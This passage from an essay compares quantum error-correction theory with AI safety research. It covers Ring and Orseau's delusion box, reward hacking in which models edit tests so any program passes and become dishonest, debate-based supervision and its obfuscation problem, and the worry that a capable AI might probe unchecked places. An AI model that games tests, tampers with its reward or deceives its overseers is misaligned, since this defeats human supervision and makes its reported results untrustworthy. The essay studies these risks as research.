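Logical qubits that share a block are also harder to operate on separately. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) tested the Helix code, a small example that holds two logical qubits in 20 data qubits. Surface codes of similar distance need about 3.5 times as many. Some of the Helix code's gates require only relabelling the ions and rotating them individually. The team performed every Clifford operation on the two logical qubits, with about a quarter as many errors as on bare ions. It also entangled them with a qubit in a surface code, which is a step towards importing magic states from another code, though it didn't import any.

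### What survived from the 1990s

| Early idea | What machines do now |
| --- | --- |
| Stabilizer codes | Use them as the common language for all these codes |
| Steane's seven-qubit code | Use it as the smallest colour code |
| Kitaev's toric code | Use it directly with atoms and in flat form on chips |
| Many levels of concatenation | Mostly enlarge one code instead, though the Helix code combines a toric code with a four-qubit one |
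| Shor's group of entangled qubits for each check | Usually use one or two measuring qubits and a carefully chosen order of gates |
| Shor's prepared state for the Toffoli gate | Usually prepare magic states for the T gate |
| Noisy quantum circuits that interpret their own checks | Leave decoding to ordinary computers |
| A material that corrects its own errors | Still rely on repeated checks and software |

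The mathematics of error-correcting codes has lasted better than the procedures for using them. Theorists could prove the threshold theorem with any procedure whose overhead grew slowly enough, but most of those procedures have too much overhead for a machine with 100 qubits.

### Kalai and Dyakonov

Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University who co-wrote a critical review of Google's Sycamore experiment, has argued since the 2000s that errors in quantum computers will not be independent enough for error correction to work. He conjectured that entangled qubits tend to suffer errors together, and that in a highly entangled machine many would fail at once. He later also argued that noisy devices without error correction are computationally too weak to produce the good codes that error correction needs.

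Willow and Helios are strong evidence against the second argument, because codes on both machines improved with size. The evidence on correlated noise is more mixed. In a model of Google's 72-qubit chip, correlated errors accounted for about 17% of the error budget, and the team expected them to matter more as other errors fell. When the team deliberately added noise, the logical error rate changed somewhat less steeply than the formula predicts, possibly because of correlations. The simplest threshold proofs exclude events like the hourly bursts, though nothing suggests that entanglement caused them. On Helios, the results of a check were noticeably correlated only with results from the same cycle and the cycles just before and after.

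Correlated errors occur, but they haven't stopped larger codes from working. The experiments can't yet show whether the correlations will stay weak when thousands of logical qubits are entangled, the case in which Kalai's conjecture would matter most.

Mikhail Dyakonov, a physicist at the University of Montpellier, argued in a 2018 article for *IEEE Spectrum* that nobody would ever learn to control the roughly 10³⁰⁰ continuously varying amplitudes of 1,000 qubits. This seems to me the weaker objection. The 97 data and measuring qubits in Google's largest patch already have about 10²⁹ amplitudes. The machine applied a few hundred gates and read 48 checks per cycle, without anyone controlling the amplitudes one by one. Google also deliberately turned every qubit slightly too far, and larger patches still did better as long as these continuous errors stayed below a certain size.

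But Dyakonov also worried about precision in practice, and a 105-qubit machine is too small to resolve that concern. Engineers will have to calibrate, wire and cool perhaps a million qubits, and keep them stable for days.

### Five orders of magnitude

No quantum computer can yet break encryption in real use, calculate the properties of an industrially important molecule beyond the reach of ordinary methods, or use error-corrected qubits to run any other useful algorithm that an ordinary computer couldn't. Nor has anyone shown that larger error-correcting codes lower error rates throughout a circuit that contains both Clifford and T gates, with errors decoded in real time. Lavasani and colleagues call such a demonstration the natural next step.

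Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, measured the gap between what quantum computers could run and what two well-studied problems require. They ran random circuits of increasing size and counted the gates in the largest one that kept at least 61% of its ideal signal. They then converted to the same scale the requirements for factoring RSA-2048 and for finding an energy level of FeMoco, the metal cluster that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia.

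| Machine or problem | Gates |
| --- | --- |
| Helios, with up to eight logical qubits available | 40 |
| IBM's Boston processor, physical qubits | 204 |
| Willow, physical qubits | 216 |
| Helios, physical qubits | 1,504 |
| RSA-2048 | 250 million |
| FeMoco | 340 million |

Helios therefore did far worse with error correction than without it. The comparison is slightly unfair to error correction, because the test uses rotations by arbitrary angles, which are easy on a bare ion but take many T gates on an encoded qubit. Proctor and colleagues also chose Steane's code for its simplicity rather than its performance. Several of them work for Quantinuum, so they had no reason to make its logical qubits look bad. If physical qubits keep improving at the rate IBM's and Quantinuum's have since 2018, machines without error correction will not reach the two targets until between 2050 and 2070.

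## Quantum computing as a precedent for AI safety research

People who want to study the safety of future AI systems sometimes point out that physicists studied quantum computers for decades without having one. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014), by Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard, made this comparison. At the time, Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on the mathematics of safe AI, and Hibbard was a computer scientist.

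"Exploratory engineering" is Eric Drexler's term for the study of devices that known physical law allows but nobody can build yet. Muehlhauser and Hibbard's examples of it included spaceflight before Sputnik, Turing's work on computation, and the algorithms and error-correcting codes for quantum computers. They wanted similar foresight for AI because the usual safety methods, testing and formal verification, work only on systems that already exist.

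Muehlhauser and Hibbard admitted that they were stretching Drexler's term "exploratory engineering," which normally means showing that a device could work. They wanted to use mathematical models of AI to find out what could go wrong, even if nobody ever built an AI that way. They also cite a closer precedent, Butler Lampson's 1973 paper on how a program might leak the data it handles. That paper opened a line of research in computer security.

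### The delusion box

Their main example came from *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), which builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could do this, but the definition is precise enough to reason about.

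Ring and Orseau added a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent rewrite its observations before they arrive, including its reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent believes with probability P that it has a box, and expects an average reward of r if it has one but doesn't use it. If it tries to use the box, it can expect at least P, because a real box delivers a reward of 1 every time. If it doesn't, it can expect at most P × r + (1 − P), because its reward can't exceed 1 if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that it has one.

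An agent with a goal defined by its observations also uses the box, to make itself observe that it has reached the goal. An agent rewarded for correct predictions uses it to make its observations easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids the box, because it learns nothing from observations it made up. Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the reward-seeking agent behaved exactly like one that sought only to survive, since a change to its code could end its supply of perfect rewards.

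Ring and Orseau did not quite prove this; they called most of their results "statements" and supported them with "arguments", which they distinguished from theorems and proofs. According to the wiki article *Delusion Box*, MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already argued that AIXI would take control of its reward.

Hibbard also used the model to propose a repair, which was to define the agent's goal in terms of its internal model of the world so that it would gain nothing by faking its inputs. The agent then needs an accurate world model, as he acknowledged in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but he thought an agent without one would have simpler and more serious problems. For instance, it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer.

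Real systems have since done something similar, which engineers call reward hacking. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a training environment for software has small flaws, models often edit the tests so that any program passes. It cites a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and others in which models that learned to cheat this way also became dishonest and harmful in settings unrelated to code. Geoffrey Irving, who had just stepped down as chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that current models still showed reward hacking and deception.

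The two cases are alike in that the system raises its score without doing the task. But Ring and Orseau's agent works out that it has a delusion box and calculates that using it will increase its reward, whereas a language model may edit tests just because training reinforced whatever raised the score. Researchers also found this behaviour by watching models in training, not by deriving it from AIXI. Ring and Orseau didn't estimate how often it would happen or suggest that it would spread to other kinds of dishonesty. By contrast, the NMR group that factored 15 in 2001 ran a version of Shor's algorithm and compared the spectra with theory. The delusion box was a good warning, but it is weak evidence that theorists can predict how an AI will behave before anyone builds it.

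### From quantum money to debate

Some people and methods moved from quantum computing to AI safety. As an undergraduate at MIT, Paul Christiano worked with Scott Aaronson on quantum money, the modern version of Wiesner's banknotes. He then did a doctorate in quantum computing with Umesh Vazirani at Berkeley while working part-time on AI safety, and later helped start the safety group at OpenAI. Aaronson went to OpenAI for a year in 2022. In *OpenAI!*, the blog post announcing the move, he wrote that Christiano was largely responsible for bringing ideas from complexity theory into AI safety.

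Complexity theory, rather than quantum mechanics, was the part of quantum computing research that proved useful to AI safety. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson recalled that OpenAI recruited him by talking about interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, a verifier with polynomial time and random questions can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, most of which it probably couldn't solve by itself. A person supervising an AI that knows more than they do seems to face the same problem as the verifier.

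In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by debate. One AI, Alice, answers a question and breaks her argument into smaller claims. A second, Bob, picks a claim he thinks is false, and Alice breaks that one down too. This continues until the claim is simple enough for a human to judge. If every claim has ten parts and the debate goes down ten levels, the full argument contains ten billion of the smallest claims, but the human judges only one. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that honesty will be the best strategy. If the debaters had unlimited ability, a judge with polynomial time could settle any problem in PSPACE.

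Real debaters have limits. When Beth Barnes tested debate at OpenAI with people arguing about physics problems, she found that a dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument in which neither side could find the mistake. The honest debater could say that the argument must have a flaw, but couldn't say where. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He gives each of Alice's claims a probability, and she has to pick one claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. If neither of them knows where the flaw is, she can't reliably beat his estimates, and her argument fails. But Alice can win only with arguments whose conclusions still hold when these probabilities change slightly, so the method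 rejects some correct arguments.

The main theorem in their first version had an error because they had defined this stability condition wrongly. Three other researchers found the error, repaired the proof and became co-authors. The same three then worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind to devise the simpler method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she says that only 50 papers support it, one mistake could overturn the claim, and Bob's chance could be as low as 1 in 50. Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity to mistakes with ρ, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Alice loses immediately if ρ is above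 an agreed limit, so she has to find an argument that doesn't depend on every detail.

With d levels, a single debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and five levels, this minimum is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates expose the false answer 99% of the time. Each debate takes one human judgement, while checking the whole argument would take about 9.5 billion. Bob doesn't have to know which claims are false, only how the conclusion depends on them. But the method works badly for arguments in which every step has to be right, because a proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100.

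Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking one question at a time. However the checker chooses its questions, some set of errors would overturn the answer, and each question has on average at most a 1/ρᵈ chance of hitting one of them. Bennett and colleagues had established the limit on quantum search in much the same way, by looking for an item that the computer had hardly examined. ρ itself has an even closer link to quantum computing, because Aaronson's 2008 paper "Quantum certificate complexity" had defined essentially the same measure.

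Interactive proofs avoid this limit because the verifier can use the code of the computation it is checking. Nobody has the code for human judgement, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that the same methods could work there. The analogy that drew OpenAI to complexity theory therefore fails at an important point, though there may be other ways to avoid the limit.

The practical evidence is more limited than the theory. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which debate gave weaker language models some help in judging stronger ones. But Irving told 80,000 Hours that models can debate for only a couple of turns before their accuracy drops sharply, while people can debate for hours. He also said that no method now used to supervise stronger AI would definitely work at scale.

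### MIRI's bet on theory

Debate is a theory about one training method, while MIRI wanted mathematical foundations that would apply to any powerful AI. In a 2015 fundraising post, MIRI explained that it looked for problems that nobody could solve even in a much simpler form. One example was how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible.

A large enough computer could, in principle, maximize a score by brute force. It would try every hypothesis about what produces the score and pick the best plan, although that plan may be to break into the scoring machine, as with the delusion box. Maximizing the amount of diamond is harder because the computer has to recognize carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep recognizing them after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to write such a program,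 however large the computer.

MIRI argued that people have a good record of building theory decades ahead of practice. It cited Turing on computation, Andrey Kolmogorov on probability, and Claude Shannon, who in 1950 described how a computer could play perfect chess, long before one beat the world champion. In *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013), Jonah Sinick listed historical examples for MIRI of people who had acted on predictions at least ten years ahead. A reader objected that many of them were well known only because the predictions had been right or had mattered. The same objection applies to MIRI's examples of early theory and to the choice of quantum computing as the precedent.

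MIRI itself lost confidence in technical research. By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that humanity was almost certainly doomed and that AI safety had basically no promising directions, as Aaronson summarized his view. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought that work on alignment was very unlikely to succeed in time. (Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend.)

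MIRI had expected its tools to be useful for any design, but the companies built their systems by training large neural networks without them. One organization's experience can't settle whether theory should come first. In June 2026 Irving and others founded Resolution, a non-profit that combines theory with experiments. They wrote that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory had yet affected how companies build their most advanced models. They were about to ask donors for $100 million to $150 million, so they had a reason to stress this lack of influence, but they were also describing the record of their own field.

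### Where the comparison breaks down

Aaronson explains the difference by arguing that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data, because without either, researchers can't find out when they are wrong. He told Daniel Filan in a 2023 podcast interview that quantum computing had no machines but had a very clear theory. Its physics dates from 1926, and its model of computation was complete by the early 1990s. Alignment had neither theory nor data for decades.

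AI safety research had no precise goal. Anyone can check the factors of a number by multiplying them, but nobody has a mathematical definition of an AI that is good for people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used to ask Aaronson for one in their weekly calls, and Aaronson promised to keep thinking about it.

AI safety also lacks a result like the threshold theorem, which gave experimenters an error rate to aim for. Resolution hopes to prove that, under certain assumptions, a training method will make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare given enough training time and data. Such guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to prove one for neural networks. The debate theorem is the nearest equivalent to the threshold theorem, since ρ and d determine how much human checking an argument needs. But Li and colleagues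 assume that Bob follows the correct strategy, and nobody has proved that training would make Bob do so.

Noise in a quantum computer also doesn't adapt to the code that corrects it, but a capable AI might look for the places that nobody checks. Aharonov and Ben-Or let an adversary decide what happened to damaged qubits, but chance still largely determined which ones it could damage. The debate theorem is stronger than the threshold theorem in this respect, because it holds for any strategy that a dishonest Alice might use.

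Testing is also harder in AI safety. Google could enlarge a surface-code patch and see whether its logical error rate fell, but an AI's good behaviour may not carry over to new situations. Irving gave the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022 that answered factual questions without saying anything racist. When his team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving fears a much larger change of this kind once AI passes human ability, because all the evidence so far comes from weaker systems.

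Aaronson was more hopeful in 2023. He expected AI systems to gradually get better at deceiving people, so researchers could learn from the clumsy early attempts. For instance, when someone asked a GPT model to write a sorting program that secretly treated the number 5 differently, the model put a condition called "not five" in the code. Models have become far more capable since then, and early failures help only if they resemble later ones, which Irving doubts.

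AI companies also have less reason to listen to theorists than companies building quantum computers do. A quantum computer can't break RSA without error correction, so a company that wants to build one needs the theorists' codes. But an AI company can sell a model without any proof that it is safe. Irving and his colleagues stayed outside the companies partly so they could speak out if they found only obstacles. The disadvantage is that they need access to the companies' latest models and may not get it without expensive security.

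The biggest practical difference may be time. Willow came 28 years after the threshold theorem, whereas Resolution's founders think AI far beyond human ability may arrive within a few years. They chose to form one large organization partly because separate groups that share ideas every six months would have time for only a few exchanges.

Unlike quantum theorists, AI researchers can try out an idea on a working system the same week. Aaronson changed his mind about the field largely for this reason. But the systems change every few months, and a result about one model may not hold for the next. Irving's answer is to combine experiments on the newest models with small experiments that reproduce a problem expected later, and with mathematical models of systems that don't exist yet. Exploratory engineering still makes sense for those future systems, since nobody can test an AI far more capable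 than any existing one.

### Who pays for it

Public agencies have begun to fund this research, with different aims. The UK's AI Security Institute examines advanced models for the government, and its Alignment Project pays outside researchers. The project's size is £30 million, according to Resolution, which recruited from the team that ran the project. The project describes its aim as ensuring that advanced systems "act predictably, safely, and for society's benefit" (quoted in Irving 2025). The institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025, according to a note on Irving's essay *Why I joined AISI*.

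ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme started with the specific bet that an AI "gatekeeper" could check another system's actions against a mathematical model of the world. In the United States, the NSF opened a $20 million programme for university researchers on safe learning systems in 2023, with some of the money coming from the private funder now called Coefficient Giving. DARPA's AI Quantified programme looks for mathematical ways to predict when an AI system will work, so that the armed forces know when they can rely on it.

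The AI Security Institute is the closest of these to the NSA in the 1990s, because it has to tell a government how serious a threat is and needs outside researchers to find out. But the NSA also had a use for a code-breaking machine, while the institute doesn't build or sell advanced models. The sums are modest compared with those in quantum computing. The whole Alignment Project is worth roughly half as much as DARPA's first contract with HRL Laboratories in 2007.

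As with Shor's algorithm, the theory doesn't depend on one large programme. The latest debate theorem has four authors. An NSF institute for machine learning supported one, a Coefficient Giving grant to Aaronson supported another, and a third works for Google DeepMind.

### Paying for the danger

Government funding for quantum computing helped the US judge the threat to its codes but also brought that threat closer. AI safety funding could likewise bring the dangers of AI closer. Li and colleagues write that AI has improved quickly at mathematics and programming partly because a computer can check the results and reward the right ones. Many other tasks have no such check, so a reliable way to supervise AI on them would make it safer but also remove an obstacle to making it more capable.

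Techniques studied in AI safety research have already started to help make AI more capable and useful. Li and colleagues point to DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 project that trained models to do mathematics with a method similar to debate, in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. An earlier example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Resolution calls it today's primary alignment technique and credits Irving with an important early role in it. It also helped turn language models into products that millions of people use. Resolution plans to automate much of its own research too, and the tools for doing so could probably speed up other AI research.

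The companies would presumably have looked for better training methods anyway, and they spend far more than these agencies, so public grants may add little to the pace. Resolution plans to review its work for possible misuse before publishing. But the problem is harder to avoid than it was for cryptographers, who could replace RSA without improving quantum computers. Supervising AI by debate means training AI systems to argue and find mistakes, which are useful abilities in themselves.

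Funders can still choose projects with less of this side effect. In 2004 the Army office and ARDA were willing to pay for proofs of what quantum computers could not do. Li and colleagues' lower bound is a similar result for AI safety, because it shows which kinds of debate can't work and doesn't give anyone a more capable model.
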